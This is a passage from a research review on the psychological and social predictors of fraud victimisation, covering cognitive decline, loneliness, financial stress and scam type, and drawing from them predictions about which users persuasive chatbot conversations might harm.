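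All of these surveys depend on people knowing they had encountered a scam. Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, instead watched what people did. Phishing emails try to trick the reader into clicking a link or giving away information. Over 30 days, the researchers sent 60 simulated phishing emails, each addressed to the recipient by first name, to 182 adults aged 18 to 90 who did not know the emails were part of the study. They recorded who opened an email, who clicked a link and who submitted information. In a separate task, the same people rated how suspicious 40 emails looked, half of which were phishing. Older participants did worse on both tasks.

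However, the score counts opening an email as a step towards falling for it, and a person may open every email out of habit. Earlier experiments with hidden test emails also found that older people were more vulnerable. Laboratory studies have been less consistent. In one, older people identified more phishing emails than younger people, and in another, young adults gave away more information on fake websites.

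These results don't fit a simple effect of age. Toomey's older participants did well against scams that had been in the news, but older participants in the phishing study did badly with personal emails that kept arriving a few at a time and that they had no special reason to suspect.

### Larger losses and scams aimed at the old

In Britain, as in the United States, older victims do lose more money per case. Button and colleagues give average losses in reports to Action Fraud, the national reporting service, and in 2022 these rose with every age band, from £2,052 at ages 18 to 24 to £13,112 at 75 and over. Dividing each loss by the average wealth of people of about that age, measured between 2018 and 2020, however, reverses the order:

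18 to 24: £2,052 ÷ £15,100 ≈ 14 percent of average wealth

75 and over: £13,112 ÷ £271,800 ≈ 5 percent of average wealth

This comparison is rough, since victims may be richer or poorer than other people their age, but it doesn't suggest that older victims lose a larger share of their wealth. They may still suffer more from the loss, because a retired person on a fixed pension can't easily earn the money back. Of the people in Toomey's survey who engaged with a scam, 3 of the 14 older ones had a job, compared with 40 of the 46 younger ones.

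Some kinds of fraud mainly affect older people. In Japan, older people were the victims in 83.7 percent of the 16,851 scam cases reported in 2019, according to *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* (Ueno, Daiku and colleagues, 2021). In South Korea, Button and colleagues report that 14.2 percent of fraud cases in 2022 had a victim aged 60 or over. That was nearly twice the 2018 share, but people aged 65 and over alone already made up 15.7 percent of the population in 2020. Cognitive ageing is unlikely to differ enough between two neighbouring countries to explain the gap. The Japanese figure probably covers a narrower set of scams, of the kind that criminals aim at pensioners.

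Criminals seem to choose victims by age, which an ordinary chatbot does not do. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* describes an experiment in which researchers used automated messages to bait online scammers, and reports that the scammers preferred a made-up older widow to younger characters.

### Cognitive decline

Boyle and colleagues tried to separate mental decline from age. They studied 420 people without dementia, with an average age of 83.5, from the Rush Memory and Aging Project. The simulated government scam later drew its participants from the same project. The researchers used yearly test results, covering 5.5 years on average, to calculate how fast each person's scores were falling. Participants then rated their agreement with five statements from 1 to 7, and the researchers used the average rating to measure susceptibility to scams. One statement was "If something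 sounds too good to be true, it probably is", and another was about feeling obliged to answer the phone whoever was calling.

People whose test scores had fallen faster were more susceptible, even after adjustment for age, sex, education and their starting level. The link remained when the researchers left out 86 people with mild cognitive impairment, a stage between normal ageing and dementia. It was a small effect, however. A rate of decline one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) faster went with as much extra susceptibility as being about five years older. Each year of age added 0.019 points, which gives

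5 × 0.019 ≈ 0.1 points on the seven-point scale

The shift is about a seventh of the standard deviation of the susceptibility scores (0.7 points), which is too small to notice in an individual.

Among people with the same starting level and rate of decline, older people still had higher susceptibility scores. The tests may have missed some of the decline, and its effect would then look like an effect of age. The word "consequence" in the paper's title is stronger than the evidence supports. The decline came before the questionnaire, but poor health or early brain disease could have caused both the decline and the less wary answers.

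The simulated government scam tested people's behaviour rather than their answers to a questionnaire. People who complied had lower scam awareness than the sceptics, but the two groups did not differ reliably in cognition. Together with the questionnaire study, this suggests that cognitive decline makes people less wary and that less wary people comply more, although neither study followed the same people through both steps.

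Cognitive decline had a more limited role in the phishing study. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested seven cognitive abilities and checked who carried APOE e4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Among the 46 carriers, about a quarter of the participants, older people with poor working memory (the ability to hold and handle information for a short time) did worst at both phishing tasks. Working memory made no such difference among the other 136 participants, and none of the other six abilities predicted the results in either group. The working memory finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because there were only 46 carriers, testing seven abilities made a chance result more likely, and the results only just passed the usual statistical threshold. Older participants were still more vulnerable overall even after the researchers accounted for all seven abilities,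 so most of the age difference came from something these tests did not measure.

People who were better at telling phishing from safe emails in the laboratory were only slightly less likely to fall for phishing emails at home. The correlation between the two tasks was −0.21, so one score accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in the other. A general memory test is unlikely to predict how people handle phishing at home much better than a test that uses emails.

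In a Japanese study, Ueno and colleagues interviewed 50 older people with cognitive decline, some of whom had mild dementia, and 51 without. Participants rated statements such as "I am interested in tempting offers", and six of these were used to calculate a vulnerability score from 0 to 18. The group with decline averaged 4.92 and the group without averaged 4.62. This difference is well within the range of chance, so the study's main comparison does not support its title.

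Within the group with decline, people with better cognition were more vulnerable. Someone who did 10 points worse on a 70-point test of impairment scored about 1.6 points lower on the vulnerability scale. Ueno and colleagues infer that vulnerability rises with mild decline and falls again once a person can no longer follow what a scammer is proposing. That is plausible, and Yu and colleagues suggested something similar about the people with dementia who never responded to the fake agency. But the people with the most impairment may also be the least able to describe their own behaviour. Ueno and colleagues also used a computer procedure to select from 20 possible predictors with data on only 50 people, which easily produces results that don't recur in new data.

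Other studies are divided. Judges, Gallant and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization*, found lower cognitive ability among older victims who were ageing normally. In a 2013 study by Lichtenberg, Stickney and Paulson, summarised in Florida State University's *Are seniors more vulnerable to fraud?*, cognitive ability did not predict who was defrauded. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* reports that more than 60 percent of studies of susceptibility attribute it to cognitive decline, but that count gives studies based on questionnaires as much weight as studies of real losses. Decline probably makes people somewhat easier to deceive, until it becomes so severe that they stop responding at all, but the effect is too weak to identify individual victims.

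### Knowledge, impulse and credulity

The evidence on whether financial knowledge protects people from fraud is mixed. In the simulated scam, the sceptics knew more about finance than those who complied. But DeLiema (2018) notes a study in which victims of investment fraud had higher financial literacy scores. *Financial Fraud Victimization Among Young Adults in Taiwan* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites research on middle-aged and older people in China that also links financial literacy to more exposure to fraud and more victimization. One likely reason is that people who understand investments also own them and look at more offers, including fraudulent ones. Knowledge could then make people less susceptible to each offer while exposing them to more offers.

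Knowledge can also make people overconfident. Ueno and colleagues cite work by Gamble and others in which older fraud victims had both declined cognitively and overrated their financial knowledge. Such a person is less able to judge an offer but still feels no need to ask for advice.

Impulsiveness is also linked to fraud losses among young adults. Yeh and colleagues surveyed 1,764 people aged 18 to 25 in Taiwan, and 47.6 percent said scammers had taken money from them in the past five years. Another 26.9 percent had encountered a scam without losing money. Because both groups had encountered scams, comparing them comes close to measuring susceptibility. Those who lost money reported more trouble with working memory and with controlling impulses, each by about 0.4 standard deviations. They were also more likely to report diagnosed or suspected attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (5.2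 percent, against 2.3 percent).

These differences are larger than the one that Boyle and colleagues found for cognitive decline, but they depend on how people described themselves after the fraud. Someone who has just lost money to a fake shop may well agree that they act without thinking. The volunteers who lost money may also have encountered more scams. Even so, nobody in the study was over 25, so it shows why cognitive weakness and old age are poor proxies for each other.

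Self-control looks less important once researchers take other traits into account. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, compared 409 defrauded students at a Chinese university with 409 people there who reported no fraud. The victims had poorer self-control and more difficulty managing their emotions. With all the traits in one calculation, however, only two differences held up consistently:

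- Gullibility, the tendency to accept false claims from unreliable sources, went with higher odds of having been defrauded (an odds ratio of 2.57).
- Truth-seeking, a part of critical thinking, went with lower odds (an odds ratio of 0.52).

Huang and colleagues measured age and cognitive ability after the fraud. They also removed 199 self-reported victims who failed checks for careless answering, which may have excluded some of the least attentive victims.

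Credulity, or gullibility, differs from general trust, because a person can believe that most people are honest and still check a caller's story. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* cites evidence that credulity, not general trust, makes older people vulnerable. Judges and colleagues also found no link between trust and victimization, but in Toomey's survey, each step up a five-point scale of trust in other people was associated with 40 percent higher odds of engaging with a scam. The evidence on trust is therefore mixed. Credulity is more obviously connected to scams, because the victim has to believe a particular false story.

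*The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* describes an experiment in which younger and older adults judged emotional pleas, some of them made by murderers who were lying, and could donate money. Older adults were more inclined to believe the pleas, and participants who were more inclined to believe gave more to the liars. Yet both age groups gave the liars similar amounts, about $31. Some other factor must have reduced the older adults' donations or increased the younger adults', so measuring only belief would have overestimated the risk to older people.

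Strong emotion can also keep people from checking when they normally would. Huang and colleagues interviewed 71 victims of telephone and online fraud, whose average age was 34. Many described a cycle of hope in which small payments, such as the 60, 390 and 365 yuan that one victim received, made a larger reward seem close. Then a problem arose, such as a "frozen" loan that only a further transfer would release, and they began to fear losing what they had already paid. The victims may have reshaped these memories to make sense of what they did. If the memories are accurate, susceptibility changes from hour to hour within the same person, and a trait questionnaire completed when that person is calm won't measure much of the change.

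The evidence on personality is even less clear. A search of the literature on internet fraud found 1,299 papers, but only 34 tested an established psychological theory against data, and their findings on personality conflict. Agreeableness was the only trait linked to risk in one study, while neuroticism was a risk in another. The evidence for conscientiousness is slightly stronger. Victims scored lower on it in the study by Judges and colleagues. Among young Taiwanese who had encountered a scam, it was the only one of five traits that differed between those who lost money and those who did not, though the difference was only about 0.2 standard deviations.

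Combining many characteristics should predict who falls for fraud better than any one alone. *Predictors of fraud victimization among the older adults in China* (2026) applies a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to 2015 survey data on 5,499 older people. Of 22 characteristics, income, spending, education and age contributed most to the predictions. Psychological traits such as willingness to take risks and general trust contributed less. These rankings don't show that income causes people to be deceived, because people who earn and spend more may encounter more scams, and some common ways of ranking predictors favour those with many possible values, such as income, over scores from short questionnaires.

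A ranking of predictors also doesn't measure how often the model is right, since even a poor model has a best predictor. A model built on individual characteristics from a national survey of 36,202 people in China was better at recognising who had been exposed to fraud than who had become a victim. Its F1 score was 0.73 for exposure and 0.57 for victimisation, where a score of 1 means that the model finds every case and raises no false alarms.

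### A prediction for chatbots

If these findings carry over, cognitive decline and low wariness should raise the risk of harm from a chatbot, and age as such should not. The prediction applies to people who use the same chatbot for the same length of time. For a measure of harm *H*, such as how firmly someone holds a false belief after the conversations, it takes the form

*H* = *a* + *b*₁ × decline + *b*₂ × low wariness + *b*₃ × age

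with *b*₁ and *b*₂ above zero and *b*₃ close to zero. If decline does its damage by making people less wary, *b*₁ will shrink when wariness is in the equation, so researchers should estimate it both with and without.

Wariness has the best support of the three, because it distinguished the people who complied in a realistic scam from the others. Cognitive decline has weaker support. If its effect on *H* were as small as the one Boyle and colleagues found, about a seventh of a standard deviation, a study would need about 400 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. The prediction about age is the most speculative, since both Boyle and colleagues and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that age still mattered after allowing for cognition. It holds only if low wariness, or decline that the tests missed, explains the remaining effect of age.

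Testing this would require a new measure of wariness. Someone may hang up on every stranger and still trust an assistant that has always been right about recipes, so the questions should cover habits such as checking a surprising or flattering answer elsewhere. Researchers would have to ask these questions before the conversations begin. They would also need younger and older participants whose cognitive abilities overlap, and they could not recruit only from online work platforms.

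It would count against the prediction if old and young users with the same cognitive decline, wariness and hours of use clearly differed in how much harm they suffered. An overall difference in harm between the two age groups would not be enough, because one group may just spend more time with chatbots.

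## Loneliness, financial stress and the type of scam

Low wariness and cognitive decline make it harder to judge an offer. Loneliness and money trouble may instead make people want what a scammer is offering. Someone who badly needs company or cash may accept a story they would otherwise see through.

Loneliness is the feeling of having less companionship than one wants, while isolation means having few contacts, whether or not the person minds. A woman in a full house may still be lonely if she feels that nobody there understands her.

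Loneliness and isolation could both lead to losses, but at different stages of a scam. A lonely person may be more likely to engage, staying on the line with a friendly stranger when others would hang up. An isolated person is more likely to comply, because they have nobody to ask when they have doubts. Once the stranger has become a friend or a lover, a lonely person who refuses to pay also risks losing the relationship, so loneliness could keep the payments coming. Jean Booth kept sending money to her online boyfriend even though everyone in her life had warned her, so a lack of advice doesn't explain her losses.

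### Loneliness and isolation among people who paid by post

US postal inspectors intercept envelopes on their way to mail scammers and return the money to the senders. A machine reads the return addresses to produce a list of households that have paid, including those where nobody would admit to paying. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* uses such a list. The first 16,903 usable entries came from only 2,857 addresses, an average of nearly six payments per address. In 2023 the researchers sent a questionnaire to 4,081 addresses, with a $2 bill visible through the envelope window. They analysed the answers of 823 people aged 60 or over, whose average age was 78.

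The researchers based their predictions on routine activity theory, a theory from criminology which holds that a crime becomes likely when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is there to prevent it. In mail fraud, a suitable target might be someone who reads every piece of junk mail or who longs for what the letters promise. A guardian might be a daughter who sees the bank statements. The theory therefore predicts more fraud victims among lonely people, who are suitable targets, and among isolated people, who lack guardians.

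Respondents reported how many times they had paid in response to five kinds of fraud over the past year. The table shows how that number changed with each characteristic when the others stayed the same.

| Characteristic | Frauds reported in the past year |
|---|---|
| Playing both the lottery and scratch cards, compared with neither | 50% more |
| Loneliness, per step on a three-step scale | 46% more |
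| Risky routines such as answering unknown callers, per step on a four-step scale | 44% more |
| Unable to raise $2,000 for an emergency | 30% more |
| Willingness to take financial risks, per step on a five-step scale | 14% more |
| Time online, per step on a four-step scale | 14% fewer |
| Living with others | No reliable difference |
| Frequent contact with friends and family | No reliable difference |
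| Asking trusted people about money | No reliable difference |

The loneliness scale had three questions about how often people felt left out, felt isolated or lacked companionship. Someone who answered "often" to all three was two steps above someone who answered "hardly ever" to all three, and would report about twice as many frauds (1.46² ≈ 2.1).

The predictions about targets mostly held, but those about guardians failed. One possible reason is that victims keep the scam secret, often on the scammer's instructions, so even a relative who lives with them can't help. Sometimes a friend brings the fraudulent offer. *Do older adults' "routine activities" increase fraud risk?* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same survey, suggests that the quality of relationships matters more than the frequency of contact. Two small studies fit this. In *FINANCIAL EXPLOITATION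 VULNERABILITY IN OLDER AGE*, Han (2024) found that the depth of 115 older adults' relationships was related to their financial vulnerability, but the breadth was not. In *Age Modifies the Interactive Effect of Loneliness and Social Support*, Weissberger (2024) questioned 342 older Israelis and found a weaker link between loneliness and vulnerability among those who felt well supported. Both studies measured vulnerability by questionnaire and did not count frauds.

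The mail survey has no comparison group, because someone at every address on its list had sent money to a scammer. It can help explain why some victims pay more often than others, but it can't show who becomes a victim. If loneliness mainly makes people protect a relationship they already have, it could be strongly related to repeat payments but hardly related to the first one.

About 35 percent of respondents also reported no fraud in the past year. Some probably lived with the person who had paid, while others had forgotten, were ashamed or still expected their prize. If lonely people were more willing to report their losses, that would explain part of the 46 percent. Lonely respondents may also have received more letters. "Suitable target" can mean someone scammers pursue or someone who is easily persuaded, and the survey can't separate the two.

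### Does loneliness come before the fraud?

Everyone in the mail survey reported their loneliness after the year in which they paid, so the fraud may have caused some of it.

*Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* (Bai, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of what happens to fraud victims. The studies reported more anxiety and depression among victims, along with shame, family conflict and withdrawal from others. The distress depended more on betrayal and emotional manipulation than on the amount of money lost. Victims said in interviews that they blamed themselves and avoided telling anyone because they expected to be judged.

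Most of the studies measured distress only once, after the fraud. In a Chinese survey of 15,322 middle-aged and older people, for example, those who had been defrauded had more symptoms of depression. The review counts this as a consequence of fraud, but the result is also consistent with depressed people being easier to defraud. The review excluded studies that looked only at risk factors, so it cannot settle which came first. A study that followed 21,803 people in China gives better evidence on this question, because it found that trust in other people fell after a fraud. The interviews also make it plausible that fraud causes some of the isolation found among victims.

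*Exploring the Risks and Consequences of Elder Fraud Victimization* (DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues, 2018) used the Health and Retirement Study to compare people's distress before and after a fraud. Between 2008 and 2012, 11,461 participants said whether anyone had defrauded them in the past five years. The researchers compared these answers with records from six years earlier, before any fraud they counted. Participants who had reported more symptoms of depression, one of which was feeling lonely, were slightly more likely to report a later fraud. Afterwards, victims were no more depressed than other participants with the same starting level.

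This is fairly good evidence that low mood precedes the fraud. It is weaker evidence that fraud does no emotional damage, because the second measurement could come up to five years after the fraud, and distress may fade by then. The researchers cite a FINRA Foundation survey in which more than half of 600 victims reported severe stress and 35 percent reported depression as a direct result of the fraud.

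Han, Lim and colleagues at the University of Southern California measured people much more often. In *Interpersonal dysfunction predicts subsequent financial exploitation vulnerability in older adults* (2022), they questioned 26 people aged 50 or over every two weeks for six months. Abrams lists the questions in *Social dissatisfaction predicts vulnerability to financial exploitation in older adults*. Participants said how often they had argued with someone, felt rejected or lonely, or wished for better relationships and more friends. They also answered questions about money, such as how confident they were in making big financial decisions and how often someone had talked them into spending or donating when they hadn't wanted to at first.

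When a person's social problems rose above their own usual level, their financial vulnerability tended to be higher two weeks later. Because the comparison is between better and worse fortnights in one person's life, lasting differences between people, such as education or a trusting character, can't explain it. The researchers also tested the reverse order, in which financial vulnerability comes before social problems, and found no statistically reliable effect. The approximate 95 percent ranges (the estimate plus or minus two standard errors) show how much the study leaves open:

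social problems, then financial vulnerability: 0.08 ± 0.06, or 0.02 to 0.14

financial vulnerability, then social problems: 0.25 ± 0.30, or −0.05 to 0.55

The study supports the idea that social trouble can come first. It doesn't rule out that financial trouble also leads to social trouble, because the range for that estimate is wide and mostly above zero. The two measures use different scales, so the sizes of the estimates can't be compared directly. The study also didn't record any fraud. Someone who has just fallen out with a sister may feel less confident about everything, including big financial decisions, without being any easier to defraud.

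*Contextual and Social Predictors of Scam Susceptibility and Fraud Victimization* (Sur, DeLiema and Brown, 2024) analysed yearly answers from a much larger group, 1,272 members of the Rush Memory and Aging Project who were aged 65 or over and free of known dementia when they joined. Nearly a quarter reported a fraud at some point. Lonelier members and those with lower psychological well-being scored higher on the project's scam susceptibility questionnaire.

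The researchers then simulated what would happen if these members became less lonely or happier with their lives. They estimated from the yearly data how susceptibility moves with loneliness and well-being, and used the results to predict seven years of scores for the same people with one thing changed. In one version everyone had the lowest possible loneliness score every year. In another everyone had the highest possible well-being score. Without any change, the average susceptibility score was about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The predicted reductions were:

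lowest loneliness: 6.34 percent of 2.6 ≈ 0.16 points

highest well-being: 11.19 percent of 2.6 ≈ 0.29 points

both together: 16.71 percent of 2.6 ≈ 0.43 points

Even the combined change is less than half a point, and no real programme could eliminate loneliness among a thousand old people. When the simulation reduced loneliness only partway to the minimum, susceptibility did not fall reliably. The predicted benefit was larger for people who were single, divorced or widowed. *Simulating Well-Being and Literacy Interventions to Reduce Elder Scam Susceptibility* (DeLiema and Sur, 2022) modelled a more modest change in the same cohort, a 10 percent increase in well-being. Susceptibility still fell reliably, and raising well-being helped more than raising financial and health literacy.

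Neither simulation tested what happens when people actually become happier. The predictions are right only if the researchers accounted for everything that affects both well-being and wariness, which might include poor health or early brain disease. Still, the results suggest that a sense of purpose and control over one's life deserves as much attention as loneliness. In the first simulation, well-being made a bigger difference than loneliness.

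Contrary to what Sur and colleagues expected, members who felt they had good social support reported more fraud, and a simulated increase in support raised the predicted number of reports. Helpful relatives seem unlikely to cause fraud, but they may notice a fraud that the victim would have missed, or make it easier to talk about. Either would increase the number of frauds reported in the survey even if the actual number stayed the same. In *The role of social-psychological factors of victimity on victimization of online fraud*, by contrast, victims of online fraud in China reported less social support than other people did.

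Loneliness therefore probably precedes some of the susceptibility to fraud, but its effect looks small in the studies best timed to test this. In the simulated government scam, there was no reliable difference in loneliness between the people who went along with the caller and the sceptics. The much stronger association in the mail survey would make sense if loneliness and fraud each made the other more likely. A lonely person who pays a scammer may withdraw out of shame, become lonelier, and be more receptive to the next friendly letter.

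### Debt, misfortune and the order of events

The FTC's 2017 survey of American consumers counted 15.9 percent of adults as fraud victims. People with high levels of debt were more likely to be victims, as were people who had recently suffered a serious illness, a bereavement or another bad event, and people who expected their income to rise substantially in the next few years.

Other surveys report even larger differences in misfortune. For *A MOMENT'S NOTICE*, Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,280 American adults, of whom 1,085 had lost money to a scam in the past year. Victims reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events and non-victims 1.9. But victims had also encountered 58 percent more scams, which may partly explain why they lost money. They may also have tried harder to recall troubles that would explain why they were taken in, and the loss may have caused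 some of the events.

When Sur and colleagues recorded bad events before asking about fraud, the difference almost disappeared. Each additional event, such as a bereavement or illness, was associated with a rise of 0.016 points in susceptibility, so six events would correspond to about 0.1 points. Even this small association was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for cognition and social life, and bad events did not predict later fraud. The participants were older people around Chicago, and a job loss at 40 may matter more. But this study, which has the best timing, does not support the advice that a recent shock makes someone an easy victim.

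Fraud may also leave people short of money. Respondents to the mail survey reported an average of 7.6 frauds in the past year, and 36 percent of them could not have raised $2,000, some perhaps because of what they had lost to fraud. In the Health and Retirement Study, earlier wealth did not consistently predict fraud, but DeLiema and colleagues found that victims ended up with about $83,000 less per household, excluding housing, than similar people who had not been defrauded. In the surveys they cite, the median loss was under $100, so a few enormous losses, or other misfortunes in the same years, must account for much of the gap. A small study by Leguizamon and colleagues, in which money worries came before the fraud, suggests that financial stress also makes people more likely to be defrauded, though it had only 19 victims.

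If a shortage of money does make people more susceptible to scams, it could do so in two obvious ways. Worry about bills might leave them with little attention for examining an offer, or a promise of money might attract them more because they need it. If worry is the cause, they should be easier to deceive with any kind of story, including a false threat, whereas the attraction of money should make them more vulnerable only to scams that promise a gain.

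### How the victims change with the scam

*Does One Size Fit All?* (DeLiema, Li and colleagues, 2022) offers a rough test by comparing different scams, using answers from 1,375 people who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau. Opportunity-based scams promise something good, such as a prize, job, investment or romance. In threat-based scams, the scammer demands money to prevent something bad, using a story such as an invented tax debt or a grandchild in trouble. The researchers analyzed responding to a scam separately from losing money. A dash means that they reported no reliable difference.

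| Characteristic | Responding to an opportunity | Losing money to an opportunity | Responding to a threat | Losing money to a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | More likely | – | More likely | More likely |
| Financially fragile | – | More likely | Less likely | – |
| Higher income | – | More likely | – | – |
| College education | – | More likely | – | – |
| Had nobody to discuss it with | Not asked | – | Not asked | More likely |
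| Chose to discuss it with nobody | Not asked | More likely | Not asked | – |
| Had heard of the scam before | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |

Financially fragile people lost money more often when a scam promised something, and were less likely to respond when it threatened them. This pattern fits an attraction to possible gains much better than a general loss of attention. People who can't pay real bills may also have learned to ignore demands for money, which could also explain the result on threats. None of these studies measured attention directly, so distraction may still play some part.

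Loneliness made people more likely to respond to both kinds of scam. In opportunity scams, however, it did not reliably affect who lost money. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that loneliness may make people more likely to respond but add little risk after that. This is surprising because opportunity scams include romance scams, in which one would expect lonely people to keep paying. But they also include lottery and job scams, and there may have been too few romance scams to show an effect.

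Lonely people were also more likely to lose money to scams that used threats, even though a false tax demand offers no companionship. People who had nobody to discuss the threat with lost money more often too. One sceptical remark can often stop a frightened person from paying, but someone who is alone won't hear it. In scams that offered an opportunity, the people who lost money had more often chosen to keep the offer to themselves. This could explain why living with others didn't help in the mail survey, where most of the scams promised rewards, since the rest of the household may not have known about the offer.

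(On financial literacy, the brief contradicts itself. It lists high literacy as protection against losing money to both kinds of scam, and then says that literacy does not protect against threats.)

Higher earners and financially fragile people both lost money to opportunity scams more often. These groups can overlap, since a person can earn well and have no savings, but the breadth of the category probably explains more of the pattern. It includes both fake jobs, which appeal to people out of work, and fraudulent oil wells, which require buyers with capital. An earlier FTC survey, which DeLiema and colleagues describe, found the most fraud among households with high and low incomes and the least among those earning $40,000 to $60,000.

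The *Investor Fraud Study* (2006) found that victims of investment fraud differed markedly from victims of lottery fraud. The NASD Investor Education Foundation, a forerunner of the FINRA Foundation, paid for interviews with 165 victims of the two types of fraud, all confirmed to have lost at least $1,000, and 150 non-victims. Compared with the non-victims, the investment victims were more often male and married, and had more education and higher incomes. The lottery victims were older and less educated, and more of them lived alone. Many of these differences would have cancelled out if the study had combined all the victims into one group.

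The investment victims answered more of eight financial questions correctly than the non-victims did, although the researchers had expected them to know less about investing. They still did better when the comparison was limited to non-victims who were probably active investors. They were also more optimistic about the future and more inclined to rely on their own experience when making financial decisions. The victims came from lists that were not random samples, so the exact differences may not apply to victims in general. But because their losses had been confirmed, the study did not have to rely on victims to admit they had been defrauded, a serious problem with surveys. Only 20 to 60 percent of these victims admitted it, depending on how the interviewer put the question.

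Some of the difference in wealth is unsurprising. DeLiema, Shadel and colleagues note in *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (2020) that earlier research usually compared victims with the general population, in which many people have nothing to invest. A fairer comparison is with other investors, as in AARP's *Survey Identifies Common Traits in Victims of Investment Fraud* (2017), which reports interviews with 214 known victims and 814 ordinary investors. The victims traded more often, received more calls and emails from brokers, and were more open to sales pitches from strangers. They also placed more importance on wealth as a measure of success and were more willing to take risks to gain it.

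Frequent trading and calls from brokers increase exposure. An ambition to be rich may also increase susceptibility, but the survey can't measure by how much, because it doesn't compare victims with investors who heard the same pitches and refused them. Police Professional's *Who fraudsters really target* (2026), which summarises a research review, suggests that educated people let down their guard because they think they can recognise a scam. This is consistent with the greater self-reliance of the investment victims and with the Better Business Bureau sample, where people who rated themselves highly at managing everyday finances lost more to scams that used threats.

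Scammers themselves help to match victims with scams. For the 2006 study, researchers analysed 128 recordings that police had made by taking over victims' telephone lines and posing as the victims. They counted 1,103 attempts at influence, or nearly nine per call. The most common tactic, used 248 times, was to offer the prospect of wealth. Callers acted as a friend 99 times, and 52 times they asked questions to find out what the person cared about. They then adjusted the pitch, so a widow who felt that life had treated her badly would hear a different story from a man proud of his financial knowledge.

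A single profile is therefore unlikely to describe all fraud victims. DeLiema and colleagues looked for distinct types among the victims in the Health and Retirement Study and found four, including poorer older people and well-educated married couples, but the types overlapped too much to classify people reliably. Participants were not asked what kind of fraud they had suffered, which may be why no characteristic predicted fraud consistently from one survey year to the next.

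### What a chatbot conversation offers

If the same reasoning applies to persuasive AI, no general profile should fit vulnerable users either. Who is at risk should depend on what the conversation offers, and loneliness should matter most when it offers company. Lonelier victims in the mail survey reported more frauds, so lonely users may also keep returning to such conversations, but we can't tell from the survey whether loneliness makes people start them. The number of friends a user has may reveal little, because someone with a busy social life can still feel that only the chatbot understands them.

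Conversations that offer a discovery, or the status that comes with one, more closely resemble investment fraud. The risk factors would be optimism, ambition and people's confidence in their judgement. Knowing the subject might not protect them much, and could even help them build a more elaborate false theory. Allan Brooks, who had a job and supportive old friends, looks more like the self-reliant investor than the lonely lottery player, although one case can't establish a pattern.

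A chatbot may also seem to offer rescue from debt, illness or a legal dispute. Financial fragility should increase the risk if the chatbot encourages a hopeful plan, such as a business that supposedly can't fail, but should matter less if it only confirms a fear. Sometimes the user tries to rescue the chatbot. James bought a computer to free a chatbot that he believed was alive and that seemed to need his help. Callers in the 2006 recordings deliberately created the same feeling of being needed by posing as a helpless young person whom the victim could save by buying something.

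Chatbot users usually choose the subject, so their own wishes may shape what the conversation offers more directly than a scam victim's wishes shape a scam. Those wishes also change, and in the Southern California study, vulnerability rose and fell within the same person over a few weeks. Someone might therefore be at risk after a quarrel and much less so a month later. The Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms* quotes two psychologists, Jacob Stanley and David Smith, who want fraud research to "move beyond static profiles of 'at-risk' individuals" and study how people, settings and technologies interact.

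Researchers who study chatbot users would have to record what each conversation was about, or they could miss a real risk. Suppose that a tenth of long conversations mainly offer company, and that loneliness doubles the rate of harm in those but makes no difference in the rest. Suppose also that lonely users have the same mix of conversations as everyone else, and that the rate of harm for other users is the same in both kinds. If a study combined all the conversations, the rate among lonely users relative to other users would be

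0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1

Although lonely users had twice the risk of other users in one kind of conversation, the study would find only 10 percent more harm among them overall, a difference that a sample of ordinary size would probably miss. The effect of financial fragility could disappear from the combined figures if it made people more receptive to promises and less receptive to threats, as it does with scams.

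## What a chatbot adds to a human con artist, and what it lacks

Scammers choose whom to pursue, which makes it harder to compare fraud victims with chatbot users. Romance-baiting is the clearest example. A chatbot could also easily take over this scam, since nearly all of the work is friendly conversation.

### How scammers choose their victims

Gressel and colleagues learned how these operations work from 115 low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and 30 people in other roles, such as team leaders, compound managers and money launderers. They divide the scam into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker.

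In the hook, workers contact many people, often by pretending to have texted a wrong number or by using fake dating profiles. One trafficked worker said that in the first few conversations, he and his colleagues had to learn the person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decided whether to continue.

In the stage called the line, the worker spends weeks or months becoming part of the target's daily life. The invented character is usually attractive, wealthy and self-made. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask for details about that business and she would not seem to need their money. The worker gradually brings up investing, as advice from someone who has done well.

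Once the target trusts the character, senior staff take over for the sinker. This stage runs much as it did for Margaret Loke, from a quick profit on a fake investment site to a frozen account. The staff often let the target withdraw some real money early on, and they may invent fees when the target tries to withdraw more. The scam continues until the target runs out of money or stops responding.

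In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on the hook and the line. They followed detailed scripts, and one worker said they only had to copy and paste. The other 13 percent handled the sinker, management, technology and money laundering. This split comes from a single division, but 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers between staff.

These scams take so much labour that workers soon drop people who have little money, seldom reply, keep expressing doubts or don't warm to the character. But scepticism doesn't always put them off. When one victim refused to invest for a long time, the scammer praised this caution, apologised for causing any discomfort and suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's account instead.

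Known victims of romance-baiting are therefore partly the people whom scammers thought worth their time. An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose that 1,000 people answer a first message, half of them lonely, and that a long courtship would get money from 10 percent of either half. The scammers prefer lonely targets, so they continue with 40 percent of the lonely people and 10 percent of the others:

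lonely: 500 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 20 victims

not lonely: 500 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 5 victims

Lonely people make up four-fifths of the victims although they are no easier to persuade.

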